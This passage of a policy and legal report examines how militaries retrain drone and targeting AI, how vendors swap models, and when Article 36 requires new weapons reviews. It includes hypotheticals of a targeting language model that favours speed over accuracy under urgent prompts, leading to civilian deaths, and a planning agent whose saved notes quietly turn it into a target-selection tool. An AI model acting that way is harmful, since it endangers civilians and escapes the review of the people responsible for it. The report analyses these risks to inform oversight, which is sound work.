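This may matter more as Ukraine connects its systems. The defence ministry founded an AI centre in March 2026, and the centre's head said the goal was a single system to recommend decisions at every level of command (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). If such a system combined reports from drones with different classifiers, it could record the same white truck as a truck in one sector and an ambulance in the next.

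### The US Navy's mine detection

Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. Domino Data Lab, a software company, provides the platform that connects the contractors' tools. According to Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026), the programme has run since 2022. Before that, engineers could update the recognition software only when the hardware came in for maintenance.

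The published figures for the time saved don't quite match:

- ExecutiveBiz reports a 97% reduction in the time needed to update models during an exercise in the autumn of 2023.
- The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brought in the commercial companies, gave a reduction from six months to a few days, according to Verdict.
- Domino says that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment from 6 months to 6 days.

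A 97% cut from six months leaves five or six days, so the first two figures agree. But Domino's page also refers to a single "6 day cycle", so it is unclear whether a complete update takes 6 days or 12. Any of these figures would be a very large improvement, but they come from the programme and its supplier. Stone (2026) reports in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* that a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment.

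A Navy programme manager said that during the exercise the team collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* lists monitoring, retraining and validation among the things the software must support. Neither Stone nor Domino names the person who approves a new model.

In April 2026, while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, it awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. The example was hypothetical, but a model retrained for the Gulf might regress and do worse on the Russian mines, and nobody would notice until the drones went back to the Baltic.

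### The X-62A test aircraft

The fastest retraining among the flight-test cases was on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots. The aircraft made 12 such test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that one team could update its AI agents using flight data and fly the new versions within hours. The laboratory also mentions changes made within minutes, but these were switches between two teams' existing algorithms, so they are not evidence of retraining speed.

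Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Lines of code are a poor measure of how much an aircraft's behaviour changed, because engineers can replace every weight in a neural network without editing any code, and a one-line edit can be enough to make an aircraft unflyable.

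Neither account names the official who cleared each change. The official quoted by the laboratory says the aircraft's safety trip system made the pace possible, and Kohler reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently, though they never had to during the dogfights. Because the aircraft's safety did not depend on the agent alone, the engineers could fly an agent before they had much evidence about it.

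An armed drone could copy this for flying but hardly for recognising targets, where run-time monitors are much less useful.

### Who approves the change

The SensorMAX sonar trial fits the phrase "between missions" least well, because ground operators updated helicopters in flight. According to Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026), Lockheed Martin describes the workflow as capture, label, retrain and deploy. The list has no separate testing step, though testing may well be part of one of those four.

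| Case | Date | Update time | Who approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukrainian reconnaissance drones | Mid-2022 | Days | Not stated; volunteers retrained the model |
| Project AMMO | Exercise in autumn 2023 | About 6 days | Not stated; the process includes validation |
| X-62A | December 2022 | Hours | Not stated; safety pilots could disengage the AI |
| SensorMAX | Summer 2026 | Under 5 minutes to retrain | Not stated; ground operators labelled and retrained |

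The accounts all give some indication of how quickly the retraining was done, but none identifies who approved it. The forces involved may have had strict procedures that they didn't publicise. But there is much stronger public evidence that militaries can retrain systems quickly than that they can test the results equally quickly.

### When a vendor replaces the model

The planning agent's language model usually comes from a company that releases new models on its own schedule. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable "within 30 days of public release". It also made the ability to meet this deadline a primary criterion for buying models. By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The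 U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

The deadline leaves little time for testing, and the department has no settled procedure for operational tests of generative AI. If a full evaluation of the planner takes six weeks, a unit that meets the deadline will use the new model for at least 12 days before the results arrive. The strategy openly accepts this kind of risk, stating that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", where a model may not do quite what its users intend.

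It also calls for eliminating "blockers" in a list that includes test and evaluation and certification. The sentence could mean that the department should remove whatever slows testing, or that testing is itself one of the blockers. A new board can waive requirements that don't come from statute. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) argues that testing and oversight should be "modernized, not eliminated", because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust.

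A unit's control over changes to a model depends on where the model runs. If the unit keeps the weights on its own computers, the model stays the same until somebody installs a new file, and a fingerprint of that file will reveal the change. If the planner sends each request to the vendor's servers, the unit has no file to check. The vendor can change the weights, the hidden instructions sent with every request, or the filters that check the answers, possibly without changing the model's name. A staff officer might notice only that the plans have become more cautious.

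A contract can require the vendor to announce changes and keep the old version running while the unit is testing the new one. The unit can also send the same set of test orders every day and look for a sudden shift in the answers. These daily tests would catch a large change but might miss a small one.

The agent's memory makes a replacement model harder to assess, because the new model inherits notes it didn't write. Liang and colleagues found that models can respond very differently to notes from similar work, so testing the new model with an empty memory would not show how it responds to six months of a unit's notes.

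### Change plans approved in advance

If nobody can review every update from scratch, officials could approve a set of future updates and the tests that each must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices, using a document it calls a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

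A plan has three parts. The right-hand column shows how each might apply to the drone's classifier:

| Part | What it contains | Drone example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | What may change | The weights, through training on new images of vehicle types already on the approved list |
| Modification protocol | How engineers will train, test and install each change, and what counts as a pass | At least 92% right on 10,000 fixed images, and no more than 5 of 500 ambulances labelled as military |
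| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | The danger of missing repainted trucks against the danger of proposing civilian vehicles, after one update and after ten |

The candidate that scored 94% would pass the first test in the protocol and fail the second.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change that fits the plan without applying again, if it follows the protocol exactly. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the plan can cover both automatic and manual updates, whether to a single site or to every device. A change outside the plan needs a new submission.

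Under the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, a departure from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to the device being seized. It also recommends telling users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance.

Manufacturers have used the scheme. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original on test data from patients whose records had not been used to train it. The developers also checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients, which is the kind of check that would have found the problem with the ambulances.

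The guidance leaves the numbers to the manufacturer. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tried to fill this gap with software that decides what happens to each retrained model. They tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original model caught 72.3% of cases, and after one retraining it caught 70.2%. A rule with only a minimum, set at 66%, would have accepted the retrained model, but the software sent it for human review because its performance had fallen too far below the original's.

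Afdideh and colleagues' software also evaluates the version in service separately from the candidate. When the researchers fed it badly corrupted data, it rejected the candidate and raised an alarm about the current version. A drone unit could face the same situation if the enemy's new paint defeated the old classifier and bad labels ruined the new one. Rolling back to the old classifier would not help, so the commander would have to stop relying on the classifier altogether. The researchers deliberately created most of the failures in their experiment and chose illustrative thresholds, so the results show that the rules work as designed, but not that the thresholds are right for a hospital.

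China's medical regulator uses a simpler rule. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, it does not allow devices to learn while in use, and it treats retraining on new data as a major change if performance differs significantly from the registered version. If the regulator looked only at overall performance, it could miss a regression. A retrained model that corrected 300 mistakes but made 300 new ones, all involving ambulances, would have the same accuracy as before.

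### What would transfer to weapons

Much of the FDA's method would work for a drone. A defence ministry could specify which changes engineers may make, set the test images and pass marks in advance, and require a new review for any other change. West and colleagues propose something similar for the Australian Army, with approved limits on model types and inputs, and simulated environments where units can test an update before installing it.

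Electronic-warfare units provide a military precedent by regularly sending aircraft new data files that describe enemy radars. But adding an entry to such a file can leave the other entries unchanged, whereas retraining a classifier on white trucks may change its response to every other vehicle. The existing procedures for distributing files would therefore be easier to apply to retrained classifiers than the procedures for checking files.

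The main weakness of change plans is that they cover only what the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes this criticism of European proposals for medical AI. It applies more strongly in war because an enemy, unlike a disease, can learn which changes a plan allows and then act in ways that would require others. West and colleagues describe an exercise in which US Marines evaded an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes, tactics that few plans would have anticipated.

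Widening the retraining plan to cover surprises makes it less useful as a limit. A plan that lets engineers retrain on "new images of vehicles" permits almost anything. Restricting them to "images of trucks painted white" sets a clearer limit, but the plan will be out of date by spring, when the trucks no longer need winter camouflage. The EU's AI Act also exempts changes specified in advance, but it doesn't settle how detailed the specification must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

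Hospitals also have better ways to discover mistakes. A later scan or biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but a drone unit may never learn what was inside a vehicle it destroyed, or that it flew past a hidden one. The pass marks in a military plan would therefore depend more on old test images and less on results from the field.

The hardest part of the FDA's approach to transfer to the military is the regulator. The FDA doesn't make or use the devices it approves, and it can take legal action against a company that ignores its plan. A defence ministry would often write the plan, operate the drone and decide whether a deviation from the plan mattered. It could leave that decision to an independent test office, but under a policy that prizes speed, the office would need protection from officials waiting for the update. A military plan would also have to satisfy the lawyers who conduct weapons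 reviews, and an engineering protocol alone wouldn't do that.

### Does the drone learn during the operation?

One view is that retraining between missions doesn't count as the system learning. People choose the footage, supply the labels, train the candidate model and decide whether to install it. The drone only carries the result, so it no more learns than a rifle does when the factory fits a better sight. Aviation regulators take roughly this position by treating each retrained model as a new system whose learning is over. A practical advantage is that this keeps retraining under configuration control, because every change has a date, a version number and somebody responsible for it.

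The opposing view treats the drone and its engineers as one system, so retraining between missions counts as learning. Retraining differs from an upgrade such as a better sight, which a factory can design without information from the battlefield. The new classifier recognises white trucks because the old one encountered them last week. The effect on an enemy who relied on the paint is the same whether the training took place in the air or in a hangar. West and colleagues use "learn" in this wider sense when they warn that without shared data, "the system cannot learn what the fight teaches it".

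The wider view describes the campaign better, since the fleet's behaviour in the sixth week depends on its experience in the first. The narrower view is right about who is responsible, but only as long as a person gives each candidate some examination before approving it. An engineer who approves one a week can read the regression results and ask about the ambulances, whereas an operator who approves one every five minutes can do little more than press the button. With so little review, the drone could change almost as freely as one that updated its own weights.

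## When a learned change requires a new legal review

When engineers retrain a drone's classifier, they can test whether it works better than the old one, but those tests don't establish whether a state may lawfully use the drone. Government lawyers decided that when they reviewed an earlier version. States wrote most of the rules for these reviews when weapons changed only if people modified them. The rules now have to cover a classifier that engineers replace every week, and perhaps one that updates itself in flight.

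### What Article 36 requires

The main rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". A means of warfare is roughly any non-weapon equipment that contributes directly to attacks. A method is a way of using weapons, such as bombing from high altitude.

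A review can therefore end in a conditional approval. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) describes an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. The vehicle distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Reviewers could approve it and give commanders a list of conditions for its use. If reviewers approved the hypothetical drone only for clear weather, flying it in snow would fall outside the approval even if the drone itself had not changed.

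Reviewers consider how forces will normally use a weapon, not every way they could misuse it. They can leave target selection out of a rifle's review because the soldier chooses the target. If a weapon chooses its own targets, they also have to consider whether it can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, so a loss of accuracy in its classifier can affect whether the weapon is lawful.

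Article 36 binds more than 170 states, but fewer than 20 countries are publicly known to conduct reviews, according to Buchan. Those reviews are usually secret, so it is hard to find out how governments have treated weapons that learn.

The United States and Israel are not parties to the treaty. Both review weapons anyway, but the United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, published by the ICRC, dates the formal US procedure to 1974, before the treaty was adopted. Lawand also writes that the duty to review arguably applies to every state, because no state may use illegal weapons and a responsible one would check whether its weapons are legal.

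Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the American legal review procedure in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Lawyers consider whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. They can also recommend training or limits on its use. This review is separate from the senior approval that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons.

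### When a modified weapon counts as new

Article 36 does not define "new". If the word covered only new designs, a state could get approval for a harmless version and then turn it into an unlawful one. Lawand therefore also counts a weapon as new if a modification alters its function, or if it is modified in any way after passing a review. Changes that troops make in the field count too, and lawyers should examine them as early as possible.

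Most versions of the rule set a threshold, because requiring a review of "any weapon that somebody modifies" would include one with a new coat of paint. Buchan says the change must be material. If a state modifies software that passively defends its own computer networks so that it can attack the enemy's, the software needs a new review. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel doesn't require one. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN draft that also restricts changes to mission parameters, says states should review modifications that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or what effects it will have.

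McKee and Colclough explain that under the US Army regulation *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), the original legal opinion on a fielded weapon is no longer valid if soldiers modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. The Army's National Security Law Division then has to review the weapon again.

These criteria match the information reviewers start from. Under an older US Air Force instruction, staff give the lawyers a general description of the weapon, its intended use and its reasonably anticipated effects. Once that information is out of date, the lawyers' opinion no longer covers the weapon as it now is. Retraining the drone's classifier to recognise white trucks doesn't change its intended use, since the drone was always meant to find trucks. But if the new version also mistakes ambulances for trucks, its effects have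 changed.

McKee and Colclough describe a rule about modifications that soldiers make. An online weight update could have the same effect on civilians as such a modification without a soldier touching the drone. Article 36 does not limit a state's duty of review to changes made by people, and such a limit would be odd. In practice, a soldier who fits a new sensor knows about the change and can call a lawyer, but an online weight update may happen without anyone noticing.

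### Learning within a fixed goal

Some legal scholars propose separating optimisation from modification. A weapon optimises if it gets better at pursuing the same goal. For instance, a gun that shoots moving targets might learn to aim slightly ahead of them. Under this proposal, the improvement needs no new review as long as it doesn't increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. Learning does need a new review if it increases the danger to civilians or creates a different kind of danger. For example, a gun would need one if it learned to fire at targets closer to civilians than the reviewers had considered, even if it destroyed more targets as a result.

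Suppose a version of the drone attacks tanks without waiting for an operator. Engineers test the reviewed classifier and three possible later versions on pictures of 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles:

| Version | Tanks recognised | Civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks | Ambulances among the mistakes | New review? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed | 80 | 10 | 0 | – |
| A | 90 | 8 | 0 | No |
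| B | 90 | 20 | 0 | Yes, because the risk has grown |
| C | 90 | 8 | 6 | Yes, because the kind of risk has changed |

Versions A, B and C all have the same goal and recognise more tanks, so the goal alone can't determine which of them needs a review. Version C makes fewer mistakes overall, but it needs a new review because it mistakes some medical vehicles for tanks. The law gives medical vehicles special protection, and the classifier the lawyers approved had mistaken none of them for tanks.

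A state could also avoid new reviews by describing the goal broadly. "Destroy enemy vehicles" would let a drone learn to attack lorries, which "destroy enemy tanks" would rule out. The test of legal risk is harder to evade, provided that the original review recorded figures. If the lawyers wrote only that the drone was "sufficiently accurate", nobody can say whether 20 mistakes in 1,000 are too many.

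William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, similarly argued in 2018 that it is acceptable for a weapon to learn to recognise civilians more reliably, but not to learn to loosen the limits its designers set to keep it within the law. For cases in between, he would have testers establish exactly what limits the learning process and whether every possible result would comply with the law.

The same setting can be harmless in one situation but loosen a limit in another. Suppose haze lowers every score by 0.10, and the drone responds by lowering its detection threshold from 0.70 to 0.60. A tractor that would score 0.65 in clear air, below the original threshold, scores 0.55 in the haze, below the new one, so the drone ignores it in both cases. The lower threshold only compensates for the haze. If the threshold stays at 0.60 after the haze clears, the tractor scores 0.65 and the drone attacks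 it.

### What the weapon could learn before its next review

Under the scholars' proposal, each review must cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably be expected to learn before the next review. Otherwise the weapon could behave for weeks in ways that no lawyer had considered.

Lawyers can meet this condition for a detection threshold. Suppose fixed software keeps the threshold between 0.60 and 0.80. Lowering it makes the drone attack more objects, so the danger to civilians is greatest at 0.60 in clear air. If the test results there are acceptable, the danger to civilians is also acceptable at higher settings, because the drone will make no more mistaken attacks. At 0.80 it will miss more tanks, but that is mainly a military problem.

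Weights are harder to limit. Suppose the reviewed classifier mistakes at most 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and the lawyers would accept no more than 2%. If each update can change the classifier's answer for at most 0.2% of civilian vehicles, then after n updates

error rate ≤ 1% + n × 0.2%

The system reaches the 2% limit after five updates (n = 5). A drone that updated its weights once a day would therefore be due for its next review in five days, but one that updated them once a minute would be due in five minutes, which is too little time for a lawyer to complete the review.

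Someone also has to enforce the 0.2% limit on changed answers. The drone's software could test each proposed update on 1,000 stored pictures of civilian vehicles and reject it if more than two answers changed. But if none of the pictures showed a horse-drawn cart, the software would accept an update that made the classifier mistake every cart for a tank. The formula is correct, but the test applies it only to the kinds of vehicle in the pictures.

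Engineers can narrow the legal review by restoring a drone's approved weights before each mission, so that the review has to cover only what the drone could learn in one flight. They can also add separate software that never changes, which could stop the drone from firing outside a defined area or more than twice per mission. As with run-time assurance in flight control, such limits work only for things the drone can measure or count.

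It may be unlawful to use a weapon at all if nobody can say what it might learn. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), states must keep a proposed ban on using lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit. A classifier that trained itself without limits would have trouble meeting that standard.

Even when limits are set, someone has to notice when a weapon crosses them. Researchers have suggested that weapons could report what they learn, so that users would know when a new review might be due. A drone can easily report that its weights have changed, but not that the change has made it more dangerous. If it has learned to mistake ambulances for trucks, its log will record attacks on ambulances as attacks on trucks.

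Labelled test pictures on board would help if there were enough of them. Suppose the drone's error rate on ambulances has risen from 1% to 3%. With 30 ambulance pictures, it would still have about a 40% chance of getting them all right (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40), in which case nobody would receive a warning. With 100 pictures, that chance would fall to about 5%. The software would also need to respond to a failed check itself, for example by restoring the approved weights, because no lawyer would be available during a flight.

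### Does a review after fielding come too late?

The stages that Article 36 lists (study, development, acquisition and adoption) all come before a weapon's use in combat. Reviews are meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield. If lawyers examine a learned behaviour only after the weapon has used it, they may not discover that it was unlawful until it has killed people. A weapon whose behaviour became unlawful on a Tuesday could operate unlawfully for six days before a review the following Monday.

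Supporters of repeated reviews reply that a review can take place after fielding and still be preventive. If reviews were weekly, for example, each one would cover everything the weapon could do until the next, so the weapon would never behave in a way that the lawyers hadn't considered in advance.

This reply is convincing if someone can describe what the weapon might learn in a week. It works for the threshold and might work for a classifier that returns to its approved weights before every flight. The objection holds for a classifier that trains itself without limits, so the state would have to freeze the classifier or keep the weapon out of combat.

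Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 36 requires repeated reviews. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their time in service. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that a single review before deployment is no longer enough, because machine-learning models can change afterwards. Buchan rejects continuous review and would require a new review only after a material change.

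In practice, Buchan's position requires almost as much monitoring, because a state has to watch its weapon to know when a material change has occurred. Small changes can add up, so the state would also have to compare the weapon with the last reviewed version, not just with the previous day's.

### When the weapon stays the same and the evidence changes

Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, argues that lawyers may have to reconsider an unchanged weapon when people learn something new about it. In Kwik's hypothetical example, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the pattern on the region's traditional clothing confuses the classifier from a particular angle. The classifier already had this flaw when the lawyers approved it, but people didn't know about it then.

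Kwik's other example is a language model that helps officers analyse targets. Officers under pressure phrase their requests urgently, and the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. Many of the targets they approve turn out to be civilian. The model's weights have not changed since testing, so a rule that requires a new review only after a modification would not require one here.

Kwik proposes "iterative review", in which lawyers would treat every approval as provisional and keep reviewing the system after fielding. The armed force would look for new information without waiting for complaints, and the lawyers would revise the approval quickly when it arrived. In the examples, the lawyers might withdraw approval from the targeting adviser and bar the drones from regions where people wear the clothing in question.

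A formal review would probably take longer than the month in which the civilians died, so Kwik also wants units to share reports during the operation. Suppose eight platoons each see the drones kill one civilian by mistake. Each commander may treat the death as an isolated accident, but a headquarters that received all eight reports would be much more likely to find the pattern. Finding it depends on somebody investigating who died. Kwik cites research showing that American assessments after attacks often rely on incomplete data and focus on whether the attack succeeded.

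Kwik presents all this as good practice, because the wording of Article 36 hardly supports a continuing duty after adoption. Part of the idea was already present in 2006, when Lawand recommended that states conduct a new review if new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, even after they have bought it. She cited a Belgian order that already required this. A government could adopt the same rule without a new treaty.

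A new treaty could also make new reviews necessary, because in Buchan's view a state must review its existing weapons again when its legal obligations change. A treaty on autonomous weapons is unlikely soon, since JURIST reports that the November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one.

### Tyres on tanks

McKee and Colclough start from a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them as military targets. The weapon needs a software update, possibly within hours. Under the Army's current system, a substantial change has to go to one central office, which McKee and Colclough think could not keep up. They suggest three solutions:

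- Legal advisers in individual units could do preliminary reviews, with final approval coming from higher up as the weapon matures.
- Headquarters could review the basic weapon once, and lawyers at the regional command could then review modifications to it.
- The central office could set up a faster board for urgent cases, with software to help sort the requests.

They also want the Army to define "substantial modification" more strictly, but they do not say when retraining on new enemy tactics would count as one.

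It is not immediately clear whether the tyre example is optimisation or modification. The retrained classifier still has the goal of finding tanks. If it has learned to recognise a tank's shape despite the tyres, the risk to civilians may be unchanged. If it has learned that a large object covered in tyres is a tank, it may attack a lorry carrying scrap tyres, or a farmer's heap of animal feed covered with a sheet and weighed down with tyres.

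The usual test pictures might not show which of these the classifier has learned, because few are likely to contain piles of tyres. The engineers would have to collect more pictures of civilian objects with tyres on them and run the classifier on those.

By the time they had done so, they would have most of the evidence a legal review needs. Skipping the review would save little time if a lawyer could look at the results the same day. This is a better argument for delegating reviews than for exempting retraining from them.

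Buchan is more doubtful about reviews in the field. Article 36 allows a commander to carry one out with a legal adviser, but the two may not understand the technology or be able to reach anyone who does. They may also lack expertise in other areas of law that a review must cover, such as human rights law. A unit's lawyer could confirm that the classifier made no more than one mistake on 200 pictures with tyres, but would find it harder to judge whether those were the right pictures to test it on. The lawyer would also be advising a commander who wanted the update immediately.

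The regional option deals with more of these problems than the others. Specialists at headquarters could decide in advance which mistakes matter most and what counts as a pass, much as the FDA does with its change plans for medical devices. Regional lawyers would then check the results and send difficult cases back to headquarters. Someone would still have to design a new test for each trick that headquarters hadn't foreseen, which would probably have included putting tyres on tanks.

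### How the rules apply to the drone

The original drone is armed, so Article 36 applies to it even though it proposes targets to an operator and doesn't attack by itself. The operator can reject a bad proposal, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The table has one row for each kind of change except on-board parameter adaptation, which has two because the roll gain and the detection threshold raise different legal questions.

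| Change | Could it endanger civilians? | Could one review cover it in advance? | When to review again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The roll gain rises from 2.0 to 2.6 | Rarely, unless it affects where weapons land | Yes, within tested limits | If somebody widens the limits or alters the update rule |
| The threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.60 | Yes | Yes, if the lawyers considered 0.60 in clear air | If it can fall below 0.60 |
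| The classifier updates its own weights | Yes | Only if engineers can limit the updates and test the limits | Before the weights can pass those limits |
| Engineers retrain the classifier for white trucks | Yes | Partly, through tests agreed in advance | If the new version fails those tests or adds a type of target |
| The planning agent saves a note | Indirectly | Only for the kinds of note that testers tried | Depends on whether the agent counts as a means of warfare |

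Retraining fits the preventive purpose of Article 36 more easily than online weight updates do. A retrained version always exists before any drone uses it, so a lawyer can examine it first. An online weight update takes effect at once unless the software holds it back for approval.

### Is the planning agent a means of warfare?

The planning agent can't injure anyone by itself, so it isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it could be part of a weapon system if it were integral to one. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, hold that a review of a missile system must include a targeting sensor that is critical to that system. The planning agent is further removed from the weapon than such a sensor, because it sits at a ground station and a commander approves or rejects each plan.

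A system that leaves the final decision to people could still be a means of warfare, which Buchan takes to include equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan applies this test to Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel used in Gaza. Lavender marked people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel identified buildings and other structures as possible targets. Buchan concludes that both were means of warfare because they helped the people who made the final decisions identify targets. Software that maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate would not qualify.

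Under this test, an agent that only plans routes looks like navigation software and needs no review. If it also suggests where the drone should look for enemy vehicles, it contributes to targeting and probably needs one. Not everyone accepts the test. Kwik notes that lawyers still disagree about whether decision-support systems fall under Article 36, but assumes that they do. The ICRC holds that a system that feeds information to a weapon is not an autonomous weapon if a human makes the decision, which leaves open whether the system is a means of warfare. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so the agent might not get an American review even if it met Buchan's test.

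A system's role can also change after a review. Assaad and Dorsey cite Project Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video. Its operators experimented with it, and it later became a tool for targeting. They argue that such a change of function should lead to a new review.

Persistent memory could cause such a change without any experiment. Suppose a commander often asks the route planner to list places near the route where enemy vehicles might be parked. The planner saves a note that this commander wants such a list, and begins to add one to every plan. A few weeks later, other staff are using the lists to choose targets. The planner is now helping to select targets, although nobody has changed its weights, code or version number. Officials would be more likely to discover this by asking staff how they use the planner than by inspecting the software.

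A legal review might not prevent the worst problems even if it took place. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed one, and that the main problem was how the military used the systems, including the speed and volume at which they produced targets.

### Precautions in attack

Commanders also have duties that don't depend on whether the planner counts as a means of warfare. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

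Suppose the planner detects a military vehicle outside a farmhouse on Monday and saves the note "enemy position at farmhouse". On Thursday it lists the farmhouse as a known enemy position, and the commander considers attacking it. The commander has to check whether the farmhouse is a lawful target now, perhaps by asking when somebody last saw enemy soldiers there or by sending the drone for another look. This check is required even if the note did not make the planner a new means of warfare.

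The duty applies separately to each attack, so it covers even a note that the planner saved an hour ago, which no scheduled review could do. It also applies to a frozen classifier in unfamiliar weather. But it requires only what is feasible. If the planner suggests 80 targets an hour to one commander, the commander has 45 seconds to check each one. The commander may also see only the words "known enemy position", with no indication that this description is based on a single parked vehicle.

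Precautions therefore can't replace a review or a test. Before any unit receives the planner, a reviewer can require the software to display the source of every note, but a commander in the middle of an operation has to work with whatever the screen shows. What the commander learns also matters for later attacks. Kwik suggests that the duty of constant care, read broadly, supports following up on mistakes after an attack and acting on what they reveal. Once a headquarters knows that the planner presents guesses as facts, it would be hard to justify another attack based on an unchecked note, whether or not a lawyer has reviewed the planner.
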